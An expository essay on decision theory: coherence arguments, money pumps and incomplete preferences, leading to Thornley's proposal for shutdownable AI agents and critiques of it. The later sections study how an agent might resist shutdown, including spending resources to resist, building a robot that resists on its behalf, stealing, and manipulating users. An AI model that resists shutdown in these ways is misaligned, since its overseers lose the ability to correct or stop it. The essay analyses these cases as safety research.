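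Baccelli and Mongin number the balls, so that ball 1 is red and balls 2 and 3 can each be black or yellow. This separates uncertainty about how someone filled the urn from uncertainty about which ball comes out. In "second-order" theories of expected utility, a person first works out the value of a bet for each way of filling the urn, then applies a curved function to those values and averages the results. For example, let all four ways of filling the urn be equally likely, let each ball have the same chance of coming out, and let the function be the square root:

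| Bet | Chance of winning for each way of filling the urn | Average square root |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Black | 2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.49 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.80 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.82 |

This person makes Ellsberg's choices, and the sure-thing principle constrains their preferences at each stage. But the outcomes are still sums of money. The redescription changed the states of the world and also required a new formula, because taking a square root between the two averages means the whole calculation isn't an expected utility. Baccelli and Mongin take this as a reason to address the puzzles directly, by deciding in each case whether to give up the axiom or the intuition that the choices are reasonable.

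### Outcomes that nobody can offer

Fine individuation raises another problem, which would remain even if everyone agreed on which splits to allow. To derive a utility function, von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that an agent ranks every lottery over its outcomes. If outcomes include part of how they came about, many of these lotteries are impossible.

In a coin flip between Rome and H(M), one outcome is that Maurice stays at home having turned down the mountains. But if the coin sends him home, he hasn't turned anything down. A similar problem arises if "nothing, after an average prize of 139" is an outcome of Allais's gamble B. The theorem requires the agent to rank a lottery that gives this outcome with certainty. But a lottery that is certain to pay nothing has an average prize of zero, so its holder can't receive 139 less than the average.

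The same difficulty affects Savage's theory. He represents an option as a function that gives an outcome for each state of the world, and his agent ranks all such functions. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption. It says that the agent's ranking includes every combination of one possible outcome from each state. With two states, the combinations form the cells of a rectangle, with one state's outcomes along the top and the other's down the side. The agent must rank every cell, including those that contradict the descriptions of their own outcomes. Filipović notes that Savage's theory already had a similar requirement before outcomes were redescribed, because it includes options that lead to the same outcome in every state, which people can rarely choose.

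The completeness axiom raises the problem even without lotteries. Maurice's six labelled outcomes form fifteen pairs, but he could face a choice between the two outcomes in only three of them: H(R) and R(H), H(M) and M(H), and R(M) and M(R). The other twelve comparisons, including the one between H(M) and Rome alone, are impractical. It is hard to see what the twelve preferences could be if preferences are just dispositions to choose. If preferences are judgements, Maurice can have all twelve, as Dreier thinks, but he has to use his imagination to find them.

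The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that avoids some of this. In his theory, the agent ranks propositions, such as "Maurice stays at home" or "Maurice looks like a coward". There is no separate list of outcomes to combine freely with states. If α and β are propositions that can't both be true, the desirability of "α or β" is their average, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is:

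V(α or β) = [P(α)V(α) + P(β)V(β)] / [P(α) + P(β)].

The agent can rank "either Maurice stays at home having turned down the mountains, or he goes to Rome" without anyone flipping a coin to bring it about. If a lottery contradicts its own outcomes, no proposition describing it could be true, so the agent doesn't need to rank it.

Mamou works through Maurice's case in these terms. Suppose staying at home has a desirability of 10 if it isn't cowardly and 0 if it is, while Rome has 6 and mountaineering 4. If Maurice thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that staying at home would be cowardly, its desirability is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is more than Rome's. If someone then invites him mountaineering, the chance rises to 100 per cent and the desirability of staying at home drops to 0. At each moment his ranking is transitive. Mamou argues that this doesn't settle whether Maurice is entitled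 to care about cowardice. Herb could use the same method, with propositions about which shares he turned down.

Jeffrey's theory has its own drawbacks. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020) examines the representation theorem that the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved for it. The theorem requires that every proposition in the ranking can be divided into more specific ones without end, so the ranking cannot include a single history that is complete in every detail. It also excludes any proposition with a probability of zero. If Maurice is sure that nobody will ever invite him to the mountains, he has no ranking of H(M). The same preferences also usually fit more than one combination of probabilities and desirabilities. Making the combination unique requires assuming that desirability has no upper or lower limit, or adding the agent's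 judgements of probability as a separate ingredient.

Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to rank impossible lotteries, but it still has impractical preferences, because its ranking covers propositions that it could never choose between. This limits what a money pump can establish, because nobody can offer Maurice H(M) in exchange for Rome, and so no series of trades can make him lose money for how he ranks them. Dreier relied on such comparisons to give transitivity some content after Maurice had split his outcomes. Anyone who wants to hold Maurice to transitivity over these comparisons needs an argument other than the threat of exploitation.

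## History in the decision rule instead of in the outcomes

Maurice and the polite guest made their preferences consistent by counting the options they had turned down as part of the outcome. The past can also affect the choices of an agent that cares only about end results, if the agent's rule for choosing between them refers to what happened earlier.

The economist Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives an example in which we can put history either in the outcomes or in the decision rule. A mother has one treat, which she can't divide, and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother can now either give the treat to Abigail or toss a coin, and that she prefers tossing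 a coin. The mother refuses to toss again, because Benjamin has had his chance.

### Two ways to explain a single toss

If the only outcomes are "Abigail gets the treat" and "Benjamin gets the treat", no utility function explains why the mother wanted to toss a coin. The expected utility of the toss is the average of two equal numbers, so it can't be higher than either.

One solution is to split the outcomes by who won the first toss. Let an outcome have utility 1 if the treat goes to the child who won that toss, and 0 if it goes to the other child or if there was no toss. At the start, the mother gets 0 from handing the treat to either child and 1 from tossing and accepting the result. Once Abigail has won, giving her the treat is worth 1, while a second toss is worth only ½, because Benjamin has an even chance of getting the treat despite losing the first toss. With the outcomes described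 this way, the mother maximises expected utility and has no reason to toss again.

The other solution keeps the two original outcomes and changes how the mother evaluates her plans. Suppose she scores a plan by p(1 − p), where p is the chance that Abigail gets the treat. Giving the treat to either child without a toss scores 0, and a single fair toss scores 0.25. If she plans to toss a second time if Abigail wins the first, Abigail's overall chance is ¼ and the plan scores 0.1875. After Abigail wins the first toss, the mother still scores the whole plan, including the chance Benjamin had of winning that toss, so she gives Abigail the treat.

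If she instead applied the same formula only to what could still happen, giving Abigail the treat would score 0 and tossing again would score 0.25. She would toss again and face the same comparison after every toss. The children would never get the treat, and if each toss cost a penny, she would go on paying forever.

### Hammond's argument for looking only ahead

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond argued that a rational agent should decide by looking only at what is still to come. He called this consequentialism, a narrower idea than the moral theory of the same name. His argument uses decision trees, which are diagrams of the choices an agent may face and the chance events that may occur between them. The main requirements are:

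- The agent has an acceptable way to act in every decision tree.
- If two trees offer the same consequences with the same probabilities, the agent's choices lead to the same results in both.
- At a choice partway through a tree, the agent chooses as it would if the tree began there.

Independence follows from these requirements. Suppose an agent chooses X over Y. Now suppose a chance event comes before that choice, giving the agent Z with probability 1 − p and otherwise letting it choose between X and Y. By the third requirement, the agent still chooses X if it gets to choose, so overall it faces the lottery pX + (1 − p)Z. If it had to decide before the chance event, it would be choosing between that lottery and pY + (1 − p)Z. Both decision problems offer the same consequences, so by the second requirement it must again choose the lottery with X. Given a further continuity condition, Hammond's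 agent maximises expected utility.

Hammond's argument depends mostly on the third requirement, which Machina's mother violates when she ranks only the two original outcomes. If the afternoon had begun with the choice between giving Abigail the treat and tossing a coin, she would have tossed. Hammond allows consequences to include anything that matters to the agent, so he can accept her behaviour if she cares about whether the child won the treat. His argument excludes only the explanation that her rule for choosing, rather than the outcomes she cares about, takes the toss into account.

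Machina objects that this requirement assumes what Hammond needs to prove. Someone who violates independence evaluates one branch of a tree partly by what could have happened on the others, so cutting those branches off changes the problem for that person. Benjamin's half chance was part of how the mother treated him, even though he lost. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences*, find this convincing. They report Machina's view that Hammond's consequentialism is "a dynamic version of the very separability" that people who reject expected utility deny. Separability here means that the value of one branch doesn't depend on the others.

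The demands of consistency over time depend on which version of Hammond's condition one accepts. Machina's version allows any violation of independence, while Hammond's requires expected utility. Gul and Lantto's falls in between and requires betweenness, which means that anyone indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either one and any mixture of the two. Even this weaker condition excludes the mother's preferences, because she is indifferent between the children but prefers a mixture.

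### Making a plan and keeping to it

The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected Hammond's requirement in 1990 for a more practical reason. He argued that agents can better satisfy their own preferences if they make a plan and keep to it. He called this resolute choice.

In Yudkowsky's money pump for the Allais gambles, the player prefers the $5 million gamble before the coin flip but the certain $1 million after tails, and each switch between them costs a penny.

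| Player | Before the flip | After tails | Resulting lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes each offer as it comes | Pays to switch | Pays to switch back | 50% chance of $1 million, minus one or two pennies |
| Predicts their later choice | Doesn't pay | Keeps the million | 50% chance of $1 million |
| Chooses resolutely | Pays to switch | Keeps the gamble | 45% chance of $5 million, minus a penny |

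The player with foresight avoids the pump but settles for a lottery they would have paid a penny to improve. The resolute player gets the lottery they preferred at the start, but must keep a gamble after tails that they would reject if they faced the same choice with no history.

Gustafsson considers this irrational because he thinks a preference between two options shouldn't depend on past events. The mother can easily answer that the earlier toss made it fair to give Abigail the treat. The Allais player would find it harder to explain why a coin flip that has already happened should make them give up a guaranteed million.

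### Options that an agent can't rank

An agent gives up less by choosing resolutely when its preferences are incomplete. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint. Adding chocolate chips would improve the mint, but the person would still have no preference between it and the pistachio. Someone who was indifferent between the original two would prefer the mint with chips. The person's preferences are therefore incomplete, and no utility function can represent them, because pistachio would need the same utility as both plain mint and mint with chips, even though the mint with chips has a higher utility.

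Suppose a person prefers mint with chips (A) to plain mint (A⁻) and can't rank pistachio (B) against either. If they hold A, they might trade it for B, and then trade B for A⁻. They would then have lost the chips and gained nothing. The philosopher Ruth Chang described a case with this structure, and Gustafsson uses it in his argument for completeness.

In 2023, Thornley proposed a rule that prevents this loss by forbidding you to choose anything you consider worse than an option you have already turned down. Someone who gave up A for B (pistachio) will then refuse to swap B for A⁻ (plain mint). But someone who was never offered A may still choose either pistachio or plain mint. The rule settles the choice for the person who turned down A without adding a preference for pistachio over plain mint.

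Thornley also argues that the rule never requires agents to act against their preferences if they can predict future offers and their strict preferences are transitive. Suppose an agent can take A or turn it down for a later choice between B and C. An agent with foresight would turn down A only if it didn't prefer A to both B and C. The rule would make the agent act against its preferences only if it excluded B, because the agent prefers A to B, while the agent preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, the agent would also prefer A to C, so it wouldn't have turned down A.

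An agent with circular preferences can use resolute choice to escape a forcing money pump only if it refuses something it strictly prefers at some point. Thornley's agent only ever has to choose one of two options it has no preference between.

Incomplete preferences can also make an agent miss an improvement. If it holds A and accepts only swaps it strictly prefers, it will refuse B even when it could later exchange B for A⁺, an improved version of A. Thornley's broader Caprice Rule also prevents this. The agent rules out any sequence of trades that leads to something worse than another available sequence would, and chooses freely among the rest. Keeping A is worse than ending with A⁺, so the agent makes the first swap. It may then take A⁺ or keep B.

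### Do coherence theorems require a complete ranking?

Thornley used this rule to support his claim that there are no coherence theorems. By a coherence theorem, he means a proof that agents are liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent them as maximising expected utility. Representation theorems don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems, which are about sets of bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. Wald's theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

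Gustafsson's money pumps might fill this gap, but they rely on premises about how agents choose. His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so the argument for expected utility is weakened if that assumption fails. Thornley can make this objection without showing that resolute choice is rational. If a capable AI system could follow the rule, we can't infer that it will have complete preferences merely from the prediction that it will avoid sure losses.

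Sami Petersen proved that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies in decision trees of any size. Roughly, the agent has to evaluate whole plans and, at each point, continue with one that no plan available at the start would have improved on. The result assumes that a decision tree can represent the agent's problem, including the probabilities the agent assigns to chance events, and that the agent applies this rule correctly to that tree.

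Petersen also examined whether past choices would gradually force such an agent to behave as if its preferences were complete. He found limits on this effect, even when the agent's decision tree leaves out events that later happen. The agent may then miss an opportunity it doesn't know about, but an agent with complete preferences and the same beliefs could make the same mistake.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued for the opposite conclusion, that committing in advance to certain trades will tend to complete an agent's preferences. In his example, an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. It has mushroom and refuses to swap it for anchovy, although it could later have exchanged the anchovy for pepperoni. The agent's designer could improve its results by committing it in advance to accept both swaps. If this would change the agent's overall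 chance of getting anchovy, the designer can use random choices to keep that chance fixed and move probability only from mushroom to pepperoni.

Thornley replies that an agent that can foresee both offers doesn't need the commitment, because the Caprice Rule already stops it from keeping the mushroom. An agent that can't see ahead may miss out on the pepperoni, but it won't notice the loss, so it has no reason to change. He accepts that a designer or a training process might notice and change the agent's preferences. That pressure would differ from the pressure in the original coherence arguments, where the agent itself has a reason to become coherent.

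Wentworth answers that real agents may plan ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will offer pepperoni in exchange for anchovy, and the agent would accept with probability p. Thornley says taking the anchovy is then equivalent to a lottery that gives pepperoni with probability 0.5p and anchovy otherwise. If the agent can't rank this lottery against mushroom, neither choice is a dominated strategy.

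A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that we should judge strategies by their final outcomes, without letting the agent have separate preferences about the lotteries along the way. An agent that takes the anchovy and exchanges it for pepperoni if possible always ends up with either pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, or anchovy, which is not worse. The commenter therefore concluded that keeping the mushroom is a dominated strategy.

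Thornley's answer is that preferences about lotteries can depend entirely on their final outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes, but that an unranked outcome doesn't count as equally good. He shows that treating it as "not worse" leads to a circle. Let A and B be unranked, and suppose that small changes to either, marked with a plus or a minus, don't settle the matter. The commenter's test then gives

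B ≻ (½B⁻ + ½A⁺) ≻ A ≻ (½A⁻ + ½B⁺) ≻ B.

In each comparison, one result is better and the other is unranked. The test would therefore require the circular preferences that coherence arguments criticise. The earlier definition of dominance avoids this because it requires an outcome that is at least as good (≽) for every way that chance can turn out, and an unranked outcome does not meet that requirement.

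Thornley also gives an example of a reasonable gap between lotteries. Someone cares about love and money, and is unsure whether love should have a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, with money getting the rest. A career as an accountant scores 0 for love and 10 for money, and a career as a musician scores 10 for love and 0 for money. One lottery gives a 10 per cent chance of a slightly better-paid accounting career, which scores 11 for money, and a 90 per cent chance of the career as a musician. Its average scores are 9 for love and 1.1 for money.

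| Weight on love | Accountant for certain | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 4.26 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 5.84 |

The person has no preference between accountancy and the lottery, even though the lottery can only give them a better accountancy career or a career they can't rank against accountancy. Choosing accountancy still makes sense on one of the weightings they take seriously.

The commenter later suggested that an agent using the Caprice Rule would be indistinguishable from one with complete preferences, because a utility function over final outcomes could explain any single sequence of its trades. Even if that is right, the agents behave differently across many choices. An agent with incomplete preferences might always choose A⁺ over A, but choose at random between A and B, and between A⁺ and B. Complete preferences don't allow this if random choice indicates a tie.

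A gap in an agent's preferences can still disappear for reasons unrelated to money pumps. Thornley concedes that an agent with no preference between A and B may not mind if someone gives it one, since choosing, say, A over B would not conflict with its current preferences. So the rule removes one reason for the agent to complete its preferences but doesn't give it a reason to keep them incomplete.

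### What an agent can do without a memory

To follow Thornley's rule, an agent has to know what it has turned down. If the person with the ice cream forgets that they once held mint with chips, they can't tell the second swap from an ordinary choice between pistachio and plain mint. If they toss a coin at each swap, they end up with plain mint a quarter of the time.

A forgetful agent can avoid this by keeping whatever it holds unless it strictly prefers the alternative. It will then never exchange A for B, but it will also miss A⁺ when the only way to reach A⁺ is through B. It could instead always choose B, which avoids both losses, but it would then behave as if it preferred B to every version of A. Or it could record the options it turns down and check the record before each choice. The mother could keep such a record by leaving the coin on the table after the toss.

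Forgetting can also be useful to a designer. An agent that gets less reward for repeating its previous choice has a reason to vary its choices. It can alternate if it remembers the last one, but otherwise it has to choose at random. Thornley uses this effect to train agents to have incomplete preferences about how long they continue to operate.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

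Thornley's aim is to build AI systems that don't resist when people shut them down, even if the systems turn out to have bad goals. He measures the length of a history by the number of steps before shutdown. An agent has Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, if:

1. It has a preference between many pairs of histories of the same length.
2. It lacks a preference between every pair of histories of different lengths.

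"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random. An agent that wants paperclips might always choose five paperclips over four when both histories have the same length, but choose at random between four paperclips in a short history and a thousand in a long one.

When the agent's ranking has a gap between a short history and a long one, no improvement to either creates a preference between them. If the two were instead exactly equally good, one more paperclip in the long history would make the agent prefer it, and the agent might then resist shutdown.

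The agent can rarely choose a length directly, since resisting shutdown usually changes only the probability of each length. Thornley therefore extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that make the same lengths possible. He expects all real-world choices to be between such lotteries, because a competent agent won't give any length a probability of exactly zero. If it did, no evidence could later raise that probability.

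Thornley then adds the principle that an agent won't pay to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, if an ice cream shop chooses your free flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours on it, you won't pay the server a dollar to make one more likely. Likewise, an agent with no preference between different lengths won't pay to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this Neutrality. The agent chooses X over Y if X is at least as good given each possible length and better given at least one, regardless of how likely X and Y make each length.

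In his numerical example, an agent that wants only paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of resources to resist it.

| Option | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected total resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares 1 with 0 for the shorter history and 3 with 2 for the longer one. Allowing shutdown is better in both comparisons, so the agent allows it, even though resisting would make the longer history much more likely. Thornley expects this reasoning to apply in almost all situations, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal.

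The agent can still make long-term investments. Suppose one action earns its user $1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and $3 at the next step. The first is better if shutdown comes early and the second is better if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't decide between them. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a rule that does:

N(X) = Σ uₗ(X given length l).

The agent adds up its expected utility given each possible length, without weighting by the probability of that length. If a dollar counts equally whenever shutdown comes, the first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. A designer can make some lengths count for more than others by changing the scales of the utility functions. The agent acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown will happen.

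The agent therefore has a complete ranking of the options it meets in the real world, as long as they all make the same finite set of lengths possible. Its preferences are incomplete when it chooses between different lengths, which it does during training. It learns from those choices to ignore the probabilities of different lengths later.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that penalises reinforcement learning agents and language models for repeatedly choosing histories of the same length. The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that agents trained this way in small grid-shaped worlds learned to choose lengths almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each length.

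### Objections to ignoring the probability of shutdown

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone with a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that if the authorities jail you, you will wish you had kept your money, and if they don't, you will also be better off having kept it. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent likewise does as well as possible given each length without considering that it might affect the length.

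Thornley anticipates the comparison and uses a similar example about paying someone not to smash your windscreen. You should pay because you prefer losing a little money to having a broken windscreen. But his agent doesn't prefer a long history with two paperclips to a short history with one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own ranking.

This answers the charge that the agent is irrational, but its users may have the preference it lacks. Thorstad gives an example from the grid experiments, in which an agent can press a button to extend a history from two steps to five. Suppose it can collect one coin in two steps and 100 coins in five. An agent that maximises coins presses the button and gets 100, while one that chooses between the lengths with equal probability gets 50.5 on average. Both have a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it compares the agent's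 coins with the most it could have collected in a history of the same length. Thorstad reports that the researchers recognise that this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Outside training, the agent isn't supposed to choose lengths at random, but it can still be reckless. Thornley imagines an agent that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing leads to early shutdown 99 per cent of the time, and working only 1 per cent. If the agent continues to the next step, it earns another $100 either way. The expected earnings are

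Work: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 101 = $100
Steal: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 102 = $3.

The neutral agent steals, because $2 is more than $1 and $102 is more than $101. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but notes that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. They can repeat this whenever they find another harmful choice, but this works only if the harm is reversible and they find it in time.

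Neutrality does not always prevent resistance. In the paperclip example, suppose that surviving an attempt at shutdown would be evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the second step. Given the longer history, resisting would then yield 10 paperclips instead of 3, so Neutrality would no longer favour allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that succeeding with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. He therefore expects the agent to put almost no effort into resisting, and so to have almost no effect on the probability of shutdown.

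A further problem is that the agent can change which events happen in the longer histories. Suppose it has earned $2 and will soon see a coin toss. After a bad toss, it earns nothing more and reaches the later shutdown time. After a good toss, it has an 80 per cent chance of early shutdown, but it earns another $3 if it continues. The average total in the longer histories is

(0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = $2.50.

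Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf after a good result, reducing the chance of early shutdown to 20 per cent. This raises the average to

(0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 = $3.33.

The average for the shorter histories stays at $2, so a neutral agent builds the robot if it costs nothing. If the robot costs $1, the agent's total score falls from 4.50 to 3.33, so the agent doesn't build it. Thornley's defence therefore depends on such precommitments being expensive enough, or on people noticing them. After the toss, the agent has no reason to pay to resist, so the danger comes from plans it can put into effect beforehand.

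Thorstad suggests instead including the past in what the agent ranks. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant that it has found than leave it, but drops it when he asks. An AI system could likewise prefer to continue operating in general, but rank histories in which it shuts down on request above histories in which it ignores the request. The request would also give it evidence that continuing might be harmful. Thorstad argues that people who expect catastrophic resistance to shutdown need to explain why AI systems would care so little about such requests.

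Thornley would welcome a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown, but he thinks it is harder to train than POST. Whether an action counts as resistance depends on complicated facts about what people want. An agent can avoid shutdown by manipulating its user, which is resistance, or by doing good work, which isn't. To train POST, a designer only has to identify the length of each history and reward the agent for varying it.

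## What follows when the outcomes are fixed in advance

Thornley could predict how his agent would respond to shutdown only because he had already specified that it cares about paperclips and compares them within histories of the same length. We can also learn more from coherence results once the outcomes are specified. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, proves one such result without lotteries, trades or money pumps.

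### A theorem about final states

In Wentworth and Lorell's setting, time runs in steps up to a final time T, and the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state. The agent has no memory of its own, so its policy can depend only on the time and the current state. Only the final state has any value.

Suppose a robot faces two lamps, A and B, each with a button that toggles it on or off. The robot has one press left.

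| Lamps before the last press | After pressing A | After pressing B |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | Only A lit | Only B lit |
| Both lit | Only B lit | Only A lit |

Let X be the final state with only lamp A lit, and Y the one with only lamp B lit. The robot can reach both X and Y from either starting point. Suppose its arm always hits button A. If both lamps start off, it ends in X when it could have reached Y, which is optimal only if V(X) ≥ V(Y). If both lamps start lit, it ends in Y when it could have reached X, which is optimal only if V(Y) ≥ V(X). So the policy is optimal from both starting points only if V(X) = V(Y).

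Wentworth and Lorell call this an inconsistent revealed preference between X and Y. A revealed preference is one we infer from an agent's choices. If X and Y are the only final states, every policy is optimal when they have equal value, so we learn nothing about the robot by calling it a utility maximiser.

These constraints combine, so if a policy has one conflict between X and Y and another between Y and Z, then V(X) = V(Y) = V(Z), even if the agent never chooses between X and Z. According to the theorem, a policy whose conflicts link all the final states is optimal only if every final state has the same value. For example, if an agent could go anywhere but always stays where it is, its policy is optimal only if all the states have the same value, because each must be at least as good as all the others.

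Conflicts at earlier steps count too. Working backwards from the end, we can give each earlier state the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from it:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t+1),

where S′ ranges over the states the agent can reach in one step. If the policy picks state C over D from one place and D over C from another, C and D must have equal value at that time. The final states to which the policy leads from C and D must then have equal value as well.

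The theorem also requires circles of choices to count as conflicts. Suppose the server will visit a diner once more, and the diner would swap mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion, and onion for mushroom. Each slice is then at least as good as the one it replaces, so all three have the same value. No two of these choices involve the same pair of slices, so they don't conflict under Wentworth and Lorell's definition, which covers only choices between the same two states. But their proof treats circles as inconsistent too.

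When the conflicts don't link all the final states, the proof constructs a nontrivial utility function. It groups the states that must have equal value, puts the groups in an order that fits the agent's choices, and numbers them.

The lamp robot has no trading partner and no money, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence isn't really about trades. This matters because people sometimes dismiss coherence arguments on the grounds that nobody is likely to try to money-pump them. Wentworth and Lorell also note that the theorem still holds approximately when the robot makes small mistakes. If the robot always comes within ε of the best available value, X and Y can differ by at most ε. These differences can add up along a chain, so the states at either end of ten links could differ by 10ε.

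To apply the theorem, we have to know what the agent would do from more than one starting point. If we only see the robot begin with both lamps off and end in X, a function that gives X the value 1 and Y the value 0 explains everything we saw.

Being optimal for some set of values is also a stricter requirement than avoiding dominated strategies. Take the person who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint but can't rank pistachio against either. Suppose that, from three different starting points, they choose mint with chips over plain mint, pistachio over mint with chips, and plain mint over pistachio. According to the theorem, they must value all three equally. But Thornley's rule allows these choices because the person hadn't turned anything down beforehand, and they have lost nothing by their own preferences. The theorem gives every final state a number, so it assumes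 a complete ranking. One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objects for a similar reason that the theorem assumes most of what coherence theorems are supposed to prove.

### When paths never meet

Byrnes points out that the theorem is also trivial if the agent always starts in the same state and different courses of action never lead to the same state. Each final state then has only one path leading to it, so whatever the agent does is the best way to reach the state it ends up in.

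Another commenter gives the example of a building with two prize rooms, each reachable from the front door or the side door. A policy that goes to room A from the front door and room B from the side door has an inconsistent preference between the rooms. But if the final state includes the route, "room A from the front door" and "room A from the side door" are different outcomes. If we also add three points for walking straight ahead, the same policy can be the best one available. When every state contains its own history, paths never merge and the theorem does not rule out any policy.

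The theorem also fails if the agent can receive arbitrary rewards along the way, because the reward for whatever it does next could outweigh everything that comes later. If rewards are only occasional, the theorem can still constrain the agent during long stretches without any.

Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. You can produce any field with some arrangement of charges, but only certain fields are possible in a vacuum, away from the charges. Similarly, they think coherence restricts what an agent does at a distance from the things it values. An incoherent system can still maximise a utility function, but that function will mostly be about the system's immediate surroundings, such as its next movement.

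The claim about AI therefore applies only to systems that make and carry out long-term plans, which have to behave roughly as if they maximised some function of the distant results. The lamp robot makes no plans, so the theorem gives us no reason to expect its behaviour to be coherent. The proof also requires the agent to see the entire state. If it can't, we can no longer assign values to earlier states in this way, and the agent may have reasons to act that the theorem does not cover, such as storing information for later.

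The commenter who objected that the theorem assumes too much also doubts that distance is enough. Every system has some distant effects, and with a suitable choice of description, we can describe it as optimising exactly those effects. To exclude such descriptions, we need to restrict which descriptions we take seriously.

### Limits on how complicated a utility function can be

We could also keep whole histories as the outcomes and accept only simple utility functions. Shah's recipe works for every policy because the utility function can be as complicated as the policy.

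A commenter on Shah's essay argued that physics already excludes the most extreme policies. For example, if a robot can observe any of ten things at each step, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of observations over 80 steps, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A robot that stored an arbitrary response to each sequence would need a table too large to build. Shah replied that one could still build a robot that twitches at random.

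A limit on the function's length excludes some twitching robots but not others. If a robot presses the two buttons at random a thousand times, a function that rewards exactly that sequence usually takes about a thousand bits to write down, so a strict enough limit excludes it. But "one point for each press of A" is very short and easy to compute, so the robot whose arm always hits button A passes whether we limit the function's length or the amount of computation it takes. We also have to exclude functions that assign the same value to everything, since those are the shortest of all.

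The robot that always presses A fails only if we compare its utility function with other explanations of its behaviour, as Fernandez suggested. Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues. An observer who starts out thinking that the two are equally likely can then use Bayes' rule:

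P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle chose each move based on what was in front of it and which way it had last moved. As an agent, it headed for one of the balloons, with some chance of a mistake at each step.

| What the triangle did | More likely explanation | Odds |
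|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

Both kinds of twitching count as device behaviour. The odds are lower for random movement because neither explanation predicts it well. The odds are higher for the clumsy route to a balloon than for the direct one because the balloon was hard to reach, and a simple reflex would be unlikely to find it.

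These results depend on the list of goals, which contained only the four balloons. If the observer added "run in circles" to the list, the agent explanation would do much better in the first row. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the triangle follows the walls. They prefer the explanation that it turns whenever it meets a wall to the explanation that it wants to avoid walls.

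They also consider penalising explanations that take a long time to compute. But their method would penalise all of a device's computation and none of an agent's planning, so everything may look like an agent. They suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily, so that a goal that takes ten bits to describe would get a weight of 2⁻²⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰. The observer thus has to decide how to penalise planning before the method gives an answer.

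As Fernandez noted, changing the programming language can shift such comparisons only by a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the languages. In the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, one person argues that a language that made very unnatural goals look simple would need a translator too large for any physical system. The critic answers that even short translators allow very different judgements. A 100-bit translator, for instance, can change a goal's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The first argument is more convincing for goals that look like random noise than for a goal like "press A as often as possible", which is short in any ordinary language.

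A system can also pass a simplicity test without doing any planning, so a simple goal may be the best description of a system that doesn't contain a goal. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. It reacts directly to the board. Describing it mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

### Counting the options behind each move

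Many writers on AI safety expect agents with very different goals to gather resources and avoid being shut down, because doing so helps with almost any goal. They call this instrumental convergence. Several researchers have tried to prove versions of it. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what their theorems imply about the danger from AI.

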